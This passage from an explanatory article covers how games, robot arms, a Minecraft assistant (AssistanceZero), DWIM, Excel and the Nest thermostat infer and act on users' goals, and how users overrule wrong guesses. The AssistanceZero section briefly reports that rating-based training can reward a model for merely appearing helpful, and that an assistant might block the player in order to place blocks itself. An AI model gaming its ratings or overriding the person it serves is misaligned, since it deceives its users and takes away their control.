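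Hougaard and colleagues warn against a direct comparison with the 2022 study for three other reasons. The new players were patients, they blinked instead of imagining a movement, and everyone had roughly the same level of control. A follow-up in the same paper helps separate these explanations. Twenty university students, nearly all experienced gamers, played by blinking at the same 70% success rate. The researchers had also corrected the fault in augmented success. The woman again helped only after failures, and 99% of attempts ended well. Even so, 13 of the 20 disliked input override. "I don't like to get babied by games," said one student who felt there was too much help.

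So neither the brain–computer interface nor the badly timed interventions can fully explain the 2022 complaints. The kind of player seems to matter too. A gamer may play mainly for the challenge of catching fish without help, while a patient who has lost the use of an arm may be glad of any success. But patients disagreed too. One thought it was nice that the woman reeled in the fish when he couldn't, and another complained that she shouldn't interfere because he was catching plenty anyway.

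The students also answered a separate question about whether they liked how the game helped them. Input override scored 3.26 out of 7 and augmented success 4.63, a significant difference. Their ratings of frustration and perceived control did not differ significantly between any of the sessions, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the students' clearest preference.

### Hiding the help outside a game

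Jochumsen and colleagues suggest that input override might frustrate people less if the game concealed it. The fabricated input tested in 2021 did raise perceived control, but it also added successes without taking any away, whereas the visible help tested in 2022 often took successes away. None of these studies compared the same takeover with and without concealment, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from hiding it.

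There is a reasonable case for hiding help in a rehabilitation game, because nothing outside the game depends on the fish and the goal is to keep the patient practising. Reviews cited in the 2025 paper found that patients in developed countries keep to their therapy only about half the time.

But false successes can teach people the wrong thing even there. One stroke patient in the 2022 follow-up played a session with no fabricated input, then one with a lot of it, and said, "I have figured it out! Slow blinks work." A healthy participant who was supposed to be imagining a hand movement clenched his stomach twice, and the ball was squeezed both times. He stopped because it felt like cheating, but a patient who kept doing this would be practising the wrong skill. The researchers acknowledge that a lot of fabricated input could hinder learning. They cite earlier experiments in which undeserved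 positive feedback helped people with poor control of a brain–computer interface but made people with good control perform worse.

Hidden manipulation can also damage trust. Two of the 13 patients thought the game was cheating them, one because a nurse had said that the patient's brain was working normally. The researchers had in fact programmed the game to ignore successful blinks in half of the attempts. A therapist could avoid some of this distrust by telling patients beforehand that the game will provide some of the successes, without marking which ones. The Saskatchewan finding suggests that people might accept this, although it comes from shooting games.

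Outside a game, the argument for hiding help is much weaker. The Aalborg group recommends fabricated input only for tasks without risk, and Hougaard and colleagues say that it would not suit wheelchairs or cursors, because the system could not predict which input to fabricate or when. A player with a fish on the hook is likely to want only one thing, as is a player who presses jump just after leaving a ledge in *Celeste*, but a person in a wheelchair may want to turn left, turn right or stay still.

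Even if the system always guessed correctly, hiding its help would give users a false idea of what they could do. In the ball game, people rated their control at 0.70 when half of the successes were not theirs. That mistake was harmless in a game, but a wheelchair user who overestimated their control of the chair as much might try to cross a busy road when it wasn't safe.

Designers may not need to hide help to make it welcome, since the students liked augmented success best and it was visible. One said it "amplifies what I'm already doing", while another said of the woman's help, "I just sat there while she fished".

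## How robot arms and a Minecraft assistant infer a goal from actions

Someone steering a robot arm over a cluttered table could want any of several objects. In shared control, the robot estimates from the person's steering which object they want, and helps move the arm toward it.

People need help controlling a robot arm because it can usually move in more ways than the control device can. A robot hand can move along three axes and turn about three, but a basic joystick has only two axes. To pick up a cup without help, the user has to keep switching which movements the joystick controls.

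### Estimating the target

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. After every push of the joystick, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) × P(g′)

Here u is the push and g is one of the goals. P(g) is the goal's probability before the push, and P(u | g) is how likely the user would be to make that push if g were the target. The sum runs over every goal on the list, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

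Suppose cups A and B are equally likely to be the target. The user makes a push that has a probability of 0.6 if the target is A and 0.3 if it is B. The probability of A rises to (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.67. A second identical push raises it to (0.6 × 0.67) / (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33), or 0.80. If a third push has a probability of 0.3 if the target is A and 0.6 if it is B, the probability of A drops back to 0.67.

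The robot also needs a way to calculate P(u | g). Dragan and Srinivasa (*Assistive Teleoperation*, 2012) assume that people roughly try to keep the effort of a movement low, where effort might depend on how far and how fast the arm moves. For each object, the robot adds the effort of the path so far to the least effort needed to reach the object from there. It then compares this total with the least effort needed from the start. The more the total exceeds that minimum, the less likely it is that the user wants that object.

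For example, suppose the lowest-cost path to either cup has a cost of 10, and the user's movement so far has a cost of 4. If finishing at A would add 6, the total is 10, so the user has made no detour towards A. If finishing at B would add 7, the total is 11, which is a detour of 1. In this model, each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, so the probability of A is now 0.73.

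The robot's own help can corrupt its estimate of the user's goal. If the robot pulls the arm towards A and then treats the arm's position as evidence, it will become more confident in A whatever the user does. A similar feedback loop arose in Lumière when volunteers followed the human experts' bad advice. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, largely avoid this by counting only the user's pushes as evidence. Their model assumes that the robot's help doesn't affect which pushes the user makes, but it can.

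### Blending two commands

Once the robot has an estimate, it has to decide how much to help. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa show that many earlier methods are versions of one formula:

Movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

If α is 0, the user has full control, and if α is 1, the robot does. Suppose the user alone would move the hand left at 10 cm per second, and the robot alone would move it forward at the same speed. With an α of 0.3, the hand moves left at 7 cm per second and forward at 3.

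Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should increase with the robot's confidence in its prediction. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they add that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. A blending robot can increase its help gradually as its confidence grows, whereas LookOut switched to acting at a single threshold.

Averaging a user's command with a robot's can produce a bad command even when both are good. If the user steers the arm left around a glass of water and the robot plans to go right, the averaged command may send the arm straight into the glass.

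*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) tested two ways of setting α. Eight students controlled a robot called HERB by moving their arms in front of a camera, and tried to make it grasp the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but stopped short of giving it full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. On half of the tasks, the researchers had the robot move toward whichever object was nearer to the hand, which at first was the wrong one.

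All the students preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot had the right target. When the robot had the wrong target, they clearly preferred timid help, which was also significantly faster. On easy tasks with the right target, the students were split, and some accepted a slightly slower mode to feel in control.

Aggressive help toward the wrong target did the most harm. After seeing the robot make this mistake, students said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether it was heading for the right object. Averaged over all tasks, the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one, a big difference when the average task took about 28 seconds. But this result depends on how often the robot is wrong, which the researchers had set at half the time. A robot that guessed right nine times out of ten might well have saved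 time by being aggressive.

The robot's confidence in the experiment also had a poor basis, because it depended only on how close the hand was to the object the robot had guessed was the goal. If a user reached past one object to get to another, the robot's confidence in the wrong object would rise, even if every movement so far fitted the farther one equally well.

### Helping before one target is certain

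Blending gives little help at the start of a movement, when no goal yet looks much more likely than the others. Javdani and colleagues point out that the robot can often still help. If both cups are at the far side of the table, it can move the hand forward, since the user will want that whichever cup is the target.

For each possible action, the method estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal afterward. It averages these costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and chooses the action with the lowest average. Suppose the cups are 40 cm ahead of the hand, with A 10 cm to the left and B 10 cm to the right, and cost is distance. The table compares two 10 cm moves.

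| Move | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Average if A has probability 0.5 | Average if A has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.6 cm |
| Directly towards A | 31.2 cm | 32.7 cm | 32.0 cm | 31.5 cm |

Going straight ahead is better while the cups are equally likely to be the goal, and heading for A is better once its probability reaches 0.8. The full method also penalizes departing from the user's command, which makes the robot less likely to ignore the joystick. When one object becomes much more likely than the rest, the robot starts turning the hand to grasp it.

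This is a continuous version of doing the part of a job that is safe under every interpretation. To keep the calculation fast enough, the method assumes that the robot will learn the true goal after its next action, so the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because the user keeps supplying evidence through the joystick, and they expect repeated requests for information to frustrate the user.

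A study of ten people with robotics experience compared the new method with blending. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. The new method was significantly faster and needed significantly less input, but the participants leaned towards blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), although with so few people this was not statistically significant.

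Participants knew that the new method was faster. One said that it took more practice but then saved a little time, yet still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Another came to prefer it slightly after getting used to it. Some of those who liked it changed how they steered, letting the robot control most of the movement and making only small corrections. One never used the joystick along one of the three axes, because the robot always moved the right way along it. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the robot, but at least one of them still finished sooner with the new method.

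The comparison included only one kind of blending. Its confidence again depended on distance, so the robot did nothing until the hand was fairly close to an object. Participants may have liked controlling the first part of the movement themselves. A blend that started helping earlier could have been faster but less popular.

### Satisfaction among people with spinal cord injuries

The students and roboticists in these studies could have picked up the objects by hand. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not grasp any of the test objects unaided. For three weeks, the participants practised using a robot arm to fetch six household objects from two shelves.

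One group controlled each movement and rotation of the hand. The other group used an automatic mode, clicking on an object in a camera image for the arm to fetch. The automatic group was faster and used fewer commands. Some people in the manual group had trouble telling two of the hand's rotations apart, which slowed them down.

Afterwards, the participants rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. The difference is small, as were the groups, and each person had tried only one mode. It was also inconsistent, since the automatic group scored slightly higher on the self-esteem questions. Javdani and colleagues cite the study's journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), as a case in which completion times were indistinguishable, so the speed advantage may be less certain too.

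The groups differed more in how they reacted to poor performance. People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and this correlation was much stronger in the automatic group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. In exit interviews, participants said they could benefit from the automation, but those with manual control were satisfied with being in charge.

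The arm didn't have to infer a goal in this study, because the user had clicked on the goal. So people may value control even when the machine has been given their goal. Dragan and Srinivasa attributed the conflicting results of earlier studies to how hard the tasks were and whether the robot's predictions were right. That explains much of their own data, but not why Javdani's participants leaned towards the slower system. The students who disliked having a fish caught for them had a similar complaint, which had little to do with how well the helper fished.

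### Assistance games

The robot arms chose among a handful of objects. A helper on a larger project has to infer a goal with many parts while the person is still working on it. An assistance game is a mathematical description of this situation. It has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows. The players try to maximise

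E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ)]

At step t, s_t is the state of the world, h_t is the person's action and r_t is the assistant's. R is the reward for that step, which depends on the goal θ. γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible goals and events. The person knows θ when choosing an action, but the assistant has only the history of both their actions.

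*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate individual replies. A rater can mistake an unhelpful reply for a good one, so the training may reward a model for appearing helpful. In an assistance game, the score depends on whether the person's goal is met, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. It also benefits from reducing its uncertainty about the goal, for example by waiting to see what the person does next.

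Somebody still has to supply goals during training. The assistant plays with a simulated person in a simulated world, and the software that runs the game uses the goal to calculate the reward. When the assistant later works with a real person, it receives no reward and relies on what it learned in the simulation.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular kind of gemstone. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. Their game is a version of *Minecraft* in which a player builds a house from a blueprint the assistant can't see. The two don't talk, so the assistant has to infer the design from the blocks the player places and breaks.

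It is impossible to list 10^400 houses and give each a probability, so the assistant uses a neural network to estimate how likely each type of block is to belong at each of the world's 1,100 positions. After the player lays out a rectangle of stone, the network can assign a high probability to walls above it without settling on one complete house.

The assistant earns one point for a block that brings the building closer to the blueprint and loses one for a block that takes it further away. The game adds no penalty for annoying the player. If the assistant looked only one step ahead, its action threshold would be 50%.

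PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this game. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the player from building in order to place the blocks itself.

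AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search depends on knowing the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the player will do or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game:

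- which action the assistant should take
- how many points the rest of the game will bring
- which block belongs in each position
- what the player will do next

The assistant uses these to search through possible sequences of actions and picks one with a high predicted score. After a batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the actions the search favoured, the points scored, the true blueprint and the player's real moves. The assistant then plays more games with the improved network.

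It played these games with a simulated player, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that the choice of simulated player mattered a lot. They compared several kinds of simulated player with real people building alone. The table shows the average share of the house that each completed.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that maximises its reward (PPO) | 96% | 99% | 100% |
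| Program that imitates recorded players | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Program that combines imitation with planning | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising program built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitator predicted individual actions well, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. Combining imitation with planning came closest to human performance, and assistants trained with this combined player were generally the most helpful. The assistant trained this way built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 245 to 179.

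Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

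Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant treated this as evidence about the whole wall, worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Wrong guesses were also easy to undo, since anyone can remove a block in *Minecraft* with a single action.

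The result shows that inference can work with an enormous number of goals, but it is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual way of training chatbots. The imitating assistant reproduced only part of that training, and it learned from just nine recorded sessions of a human helper. The researchers left out learning from ratings because it was unclear how people should rate a single action, such as one step to the left.

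### Missing goals and wrong models of people

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals on the robot's list. Suppose the list contains only cups A and B, but the user wants a spoon a little beyond A. Each push towards the spoon may fit both cups poorly. If it fits A twice as well as B, the probability of A still rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one push and 0.80 after two, just as it would if the user wanted A. Once that probability is high enough, the robot starts pulling the hand towards A, and more pushes like these raise the probability further.

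A robot can guard against pursuing the wrong goal by also checking how well its best guess explains the user's input. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, describe a robot that detects when none of its known goals explains the input, and then gives back control. It can then learn the new goal by watching the person do the task unhindered, and add it to its list. They report that this approach maintained good performance in a case study and a user study.

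But a poor fit can also mean that the robot's list of goals is right and its model of how the person moves is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some people steered straight for an object, while others moved along one axis at a time. Some went over obstacles and others around them. A robot that assumes direct paths would infer that a person who goes all the way to the right before going forward wants something on the right. Handing back control would help someone whose goal isn't on the list, but it could leave a person with an unsteady hand without help when they need it most.

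A wrong model can also make the robot too sure of a listed goal. In the two-cup example, the robot assumed that each push was twice as likely if the target was A. If the user's hand shakes so much that the true ratio is only 1.2, the probability of A after two pushes should be 0.59, but the robot will still calculate 0.80. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning each user's habits over time, but warn that a robot that helps aggressively while learning may mistake the user's struggle against it for their normal way of moving. They also suggest displaying the prediction and the robot's confidence in it, so that users can learn which movements make their aim clear.

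AssistanceZero has both problems in a milder form. Its network can represent any arrangement of blocks, so no building is ruled out, but the assistant learned from houses, and the people in the study built other houses from the same collection. It would probably be much less useful to someone building a ship. It also did worst after training with simulated players that maximised their reward, which suggests that an assistant can learn to interpret behaviour that real players don't show. Even a perfect model of how people build would not account for a player who wanted to build the roof without help, because the game's only goal is to match the blueprint.

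Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Training would then encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. But a simulated user with a full task description might answer those questions much more readily than a person who had never thought about them.

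## How users overrule a wrong guess in DWIM, Excel and the Nest thermostat

Players in the *Minecraft* study could correct the assistant, and show it what they wanted, by breaking a single block. Most programs are harder to overrule. DWIM, an error corrector for programmers, asked users to approve many of its corrections before making them. Microsoft Excel let users switch off one of its guesses only after it had been corrupting scientific data for about two decades. The Nest thermostat learned from its owners' corrections, sometimes when they didn't want it to.

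### Approval before a correction takes effect

Warren Teitelman added DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", to a version of the programming language Lisp in 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*. It became part of Interlisp, a system in which programmers wrote, ran and repaired their programs in a single session. DWIM acted only when Lisp hit an error, such as a command that didn't exist. It tried to work out what the user had meant, fixed the mistake and let the program carry on.

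According to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, DWIM corrected spelling by comparing an unknown word with a list of names, including ones the user had typed recently. It scored each name by the percentage of the longer word's letters that matched. PRETTYPRNT, for example, matches ten of the eleven letters in the command PRETTYPRINT, a score of 91%. DWIM normally required at least 70%, which allows one wrong letter in a four-letter word. If two names were equally close, it made no correction. It would probably change VONS to CONS, but it left CONZ alone because CONZ is one letter away from both CONS and COND.

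DWIM also corrected mistyped parentheses. On many keyboards the left parenthesis shares a key with 9, so a programmer who didn't press Shift might type 9SUB1 instead of (SUB1.

In trusting mode, DWIM made most corrections to a program immediately and printed a line showing what it had changed. In cautious mode, the initial setting, it displayed the proposed correction and waited for the user to type Y or N. If the user typed nothing for a set time (ten seconds in Interlisp's source code), DWIM made the correction. The user could press the space bar to stop the timer.

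DWIM's cautious and trusting modes were less different than their names suggest. Even in trusting mode, DWIM asked before repairing a parenthesis in a program and waited three times as long for the answer, probably because a parenthesis can change the structure of a whole expression. But when the user typed a command to run at once, DWIM corrected its spelling without asking, even in cautious mode.

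The timed default treats silence as consent, although the user may have left the room. Suppose DWIM proposes 100 corrections, of which 95 are right, and the user is away for 20 of them. If wrong guesses are just as common while the user is away, DWIM makes one wrong correction without the user seeing it. If silence meant no, DWIM would not make that correction, but 19 programs would stop when the proposed correction was right. Silence should therefore mean yes only if one wrong correction does less harm than 19 needless stops. DWIM changed the default to no when it was checking a program without running it, presumably because a refusal then caused less disruption.

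DWIM also guarded against accidental approval. Interlisp users could type their next command before the last one had finished, so a stray Y might have counted as approval. Before asking a question, DWIM therefore sounded a warning and set aside anything the user had already typed.

The manual reports that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, based on experience with many users, but it gives no figures. It also argues that wrong corrections did no harm, because the program had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway. The user could interrupt the program, reverse the change with the UNDO command and fix the mistake by hand. The manual allows one exception, a correction that starts a destructive operation and loses information before the user can stop it. The 1983 edition, from Xerox PARC, where Teitelman worked, says this had not yet happened.

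Programmers tell a story about DWIM guessing wrong. In the version in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, Teitelman had added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC. A colleague typed "delete \*$" to delete some backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. No such files existed, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete \*", which covers every file, and started deleting. The colleague stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

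This anecdote has no date or named victim. It concerns a command interpreter, not Interlisp's error corrector, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the manual. But it points to a weakness in Interlisp's rules. Cautious mode asked for approval before changing a stored program, which UNDO could restore, but ran a respelled command without asking, even though the command might do something UNDO could not reverse.

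Even correct repairs can have drawbacks. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a textbook's warning that accepting badly formed expressions can "hide the occurrence of errors that would otherwise be easily detected". DWIM reduced this risk by printing a message about nearly every change. It also repaired the faulty line in the program itself where it could, so the same error would not recur on every run.

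### Switching off the guess

If someone types MARCH1, Excel normally converts it to 1 March. This is a good guess in an office, but *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* points out that spreadsheets infer intent from patterns in business and finance, which may not hold in a laboratory. MARCH1 used to be the official symbol for a human gene, and so did SEPT2, which Excel turned into 2 September.

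Researchers first described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched the Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. They found converted names in 704 of the 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists (19.6%). The rate was 13.8% in the journal that had published the 2004 warning.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the 2016 paper's publicity to have reduced the problem. They screened a wider range of journals from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. That rate is about one and a half times the 2016 paper's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the sample was different and the new software also detected names that had turned into five-digit numbers. Such numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected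 files the researchers examined by type. Without them, the rate would be roughly 26%, so the wider sample probably explains much of the remaining difference. Within the new survey, the rate was nearly the same in 2014 (30.1%) and 2020 (31.4%).

So many errors got into print because Excel didn't tell users it had changed their data. DWIM stepped in after the user's program had already failed, but Excel converts valid input into a valid date, so no error message appears. Researchers also rarely type gene names one at a time. They open or paste a list that another program has produced, and Excel converts the names as it loads them. According to *The importance of being the HGNC*, users often had lists of tens of thousands of genes and no idea that this was happening. If 27 names change in a list of 20,000, that is about one row in 740, and the first screen may not show any of them.

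A user who does notice a date can easily make matters worse. Excel stores dates as a count of days since the start of 1900, so changing the cell's format to text turns 1 March 2020 into 43891 instead of restoring MARCH1. It may also be impossible to recover the original name from the date alone. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing such files, notes that Mar-01 could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1, a different gene. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 166 contained no other information that would identify the genes.

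Users could prevent the conversion by formatting the cells as text before entering the data, but only if they already knew about the problem. Ziemann and colleagues reported that Excel had no way to turn the conversion off permanently. Switching programs wasn't a reliable solution either. In 2016, Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice converted them, but when Abeysooriya and colleagues tested both for the 2021 paper, they found the reverse.

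The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which assigns official symbols to human genes, first tried to publicise the settings that prevented conversion. HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020) explains that the committee could not reach everyone who listed genes in Excel, so it decided to change the symbols instead. Researchers who worked on the genes had mixed reactions, and the committee consulted them several times before changing the symbols during 2019. It announced the 27 changes in August 2020. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, MARC1 became MTARC1, and the SEPT genes became SEPTIN genes.

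The geneticists adapted their input to the software's guess, like the *Street Fighter* players who learned to pause before throwing a fireball. Changing gene symbols was risky because doctors use them too. Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues (2020) warn in *Genenames.org* that changing the symbol of a gene associated with disease could lead to a wrong diagnosis, so the committee now tries to keep symbols stable.

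The new names also could not repair old files or protect every gene. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms. Which names Excel converts also depends on the language of the user's computer. The human gene AGO2 had become 2 August in a few files, probably because "ago" is short for August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. *Gene Updater* examined 81 files with gene symbols from papers published in June 2022, nearly two years after the announcement, and found dates in 28 of them.

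On 19 October 2023, after about a year of testing, Microsoft made a setting broadly available that lets users stop Excel from converting strings of letters and numbers into dates, MyBroadband reported. Users can also choose to be warned when they open a text file that Excel is about to convert, and can then open it once without the conversion. The setting doesn't work while a macro (a stored sequence of commands) is running.

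An off switch suits this problem because each person's needs are fairly constant. A geneticist who never wants MARCH1 to become a date can turn the conversion off once, and an accountant can leave it on. But the conversion is still on by default, so the setting mainly helps people who have already discovered the problem. The optional warning reveals the problem better because it appears before the data changes, but users have to turn it on first.

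Spreadsheets still turn other kinds of data into dates. *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, a 2026 survey of patients in Türkiye, recorded multiple answers as codes separated by full stops. The spreadsheet software, which the paper doesn't name, converted 11 of these entries to dates, changing "1.3.4" to 1 March 2004, for example. The researchers worked out the original codes from the dates and confirmed all 11 against the paper questionnaires. A geneticist with an old list of 20,000 gene names seldom has a paper original to check.

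### Corrections that a thermostat learns from

The first Nest thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable model cost $30 to $40. Owners could set a schedule themselves or just turn the temperature up or down as they liked. After about a week, the Nest used these adjustments to create a schedule, which it kept revising. If its motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and cut back the heating or cooling.

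Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households between February and September 2012. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was much easier to control than their old thermostats, especially from a phone. Nine thought it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these had regular routines. Eight thought its learning didn't work well.

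One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest then treated this as a daily preference. He had been happy with the device six months earlier but was now thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant had the opposite problem. This person set the temperature to 75°F for the evening and wanted it to stay there at least for the night, but the Nest changed it back, and the participant called it "arrogant".

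Other households ended up with schedules full of small temperature changes, because the Nest seemed to store each adjustment instead of finding a sensible average. One man played with his new thermostat all week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three adjustments a day. Others edited the schedule by hand, and several checked it regularly for mistakes. Another man set his schedule manually from the start because he didn't want the device to learn from his family, who he thought chose wasteful temperatures.

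These workarounds were partly guesswork, because the Nest did not show what it had learned or why. The man who had erased his schedule later deleted some temporary changes and found that the device had stopped learning, which he thought was probably his own fault. Another participant repeatedly corrected the Nest when it registered the house as empty while he was home. When it later failed to detect that he was out, he suspected that he had corrected it too often. Months afterwards, he decided that the thermostat was badly placed to detect movement.

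Some people switched a feature off and lost its benefits as well. One participant was working at home when the Nest treated the house as empty and let the temperature rise to about 80°F. He disabled the motion-based feature. A week later he discovered the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he left the feature off because he didn't trust it.

Yang and Newman studied only the first version of the Nest and did not set out to measure whether it was a success. Their participants were mostly affluent men who liked new technology, and 18 of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostats were men. They were probably more willing than most people to edit schedules and try workarounds. A household without an enthusiast might have put up with a bad schedule or stopped using the learning feature.

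### Why one override may mean "now" or "always"

Someone who turns down a thermostat at seven on a Tuesday evening might want the new temperature for an hour, for the length of a visit, every Tuesday or every evening. The input is the same in each case. Approving one of DWIM's corrections was less ambiguous, because the user was answering a question about a particular line of a program.

A device can learn more by waiting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the adjustment is part of a new routine. If it is, the chance that the owner will make the same change the next evening is 90%, and if it isn't, the chance is 10%. If the owner repeats the change, the probability of a routine rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If not, it falls to under 5%.

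If the thermostat makes the change itself on the second evening, it loses most of this evidence. The owner no longer has a reason to touch the control, and an owner who doesn't turn the temperature back may be comfortable, out of the house or wearing a sweater. Yang and Newman point out that people often notice a thermostat's automatic changes late or not at all.

Waiting for more evidence would not have solved the problem of the pregnant daughter. If she had stayed for two weeks, her father might have made the same adjustment every evening, which would have looked like a new routine until she went home. Better sensors might have detected a guest, but Yang and Newman argue that some routines are unstable and some events too rare to form a pattern, however much a system measures.

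Yang and Newman therefore suggest "exception flagging", in which the device keeps learning from adjustments but the user can mark one for it to ignore. The father could have pressed a button meaning "don't learn this". Such a feature would be simple to build, but people may not know at the time that a change is temporary, and it is unclear when the device should ask them to review earlier changes. They did not test the idea.

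Exception flagging also makes "always" the default. A designer could instead treat every adjustment as temporary unless the user asks to keep it, much as the camera in *Journey* eventually resumes its own movement after the player has turned it. The choice depends partly on how much trouble each mistake causes. An owner whose lasting change is treated as temporary has to make it again the next day, whereas a temporary change treated as lasting may leave the house too cold every evening until somebody notices. Making changes temporary by default therefore suits people with irregular lives. It suits people with steady routines less well, because they bought the Nest to avoid programming a thermostat and would have to confirm many changes that it already learned correctly.

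### Coding assistants that remember earlier clarifications

A programmer who asks a coding assistant to "normalize" a column of numbers may want them rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or converted to z-scores, which measure each number's distance from the average in standard deviations. If the programmer has explained in earlier sessions that "normalize" means z-scores, a good human colleague would stop asking. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same.

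Their benchmark, CAPA, contains 600 coding sessions with simulated users. The researchers started with short programming tasks that had clear instructions and tests. They then made the requests unclear by giving each user two of six consistent habits, such as using a term in a personal sense or leaving out a requirement that seemed obvious to them. For every combination of user profile and habits, the model could see five finished sessions, including the user's clarifications, before it attempted five new tasks. It could ask questions or submit code, and had up to eight turns to pass the tests.

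Across 12 models, access to the user's history raised the share of tasks solved on the first reply by an average of 15.6 percentage points, but raised the share solved within eight turns by only 6.8 points. History therefore mostly helped models reach the right program sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 60.3% of tasks on the first reply with history and 24.3% without it. Within eight turns, it solved 90.0% with history and 88.0% without it. The two models tested on the original, unambiguous tasks solved about 90% on the first reply.

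To test whether the improvement came from knowing the person, Xu and colleagues then gave three models five finished sessions from other users. They also added a second model that checked whether the user's own history settled the question. If it did, this model pointed out the most useful earlier session, and if not, it indicated what the assistant still needed to ask. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first reply.

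| History available | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users' sessions | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| The same user's sessions | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| The same user's sessions, with a check | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained 28.7 points from seeing finished sessions, but only 2 of those points depended on the sessions coming from the right user. For GLM-5.2, 12 of the 28 points did. Sessions from any user may have shown the models what kinds of detail these users tended to omit, or led them to submit code instead of asking first. There were only six habits and each user had two, so another user chosen at random would share at least one habit about 60% of the time. The comparison may therefore understate how much personal history would help if users differed more.

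All three models solved fewer tasks on the first reply with either of two existing memory systems than when they were shown the full past sessions. One system, mem0, extracts facts from past conversations, and the other, A-mem, organises them into linked notes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the systems are designed to store and retrieve facts, not to recognise how a user's unclear requests are usually resolved. For example, a note that someone once chose z-scores might leave out the conversation that showed why.

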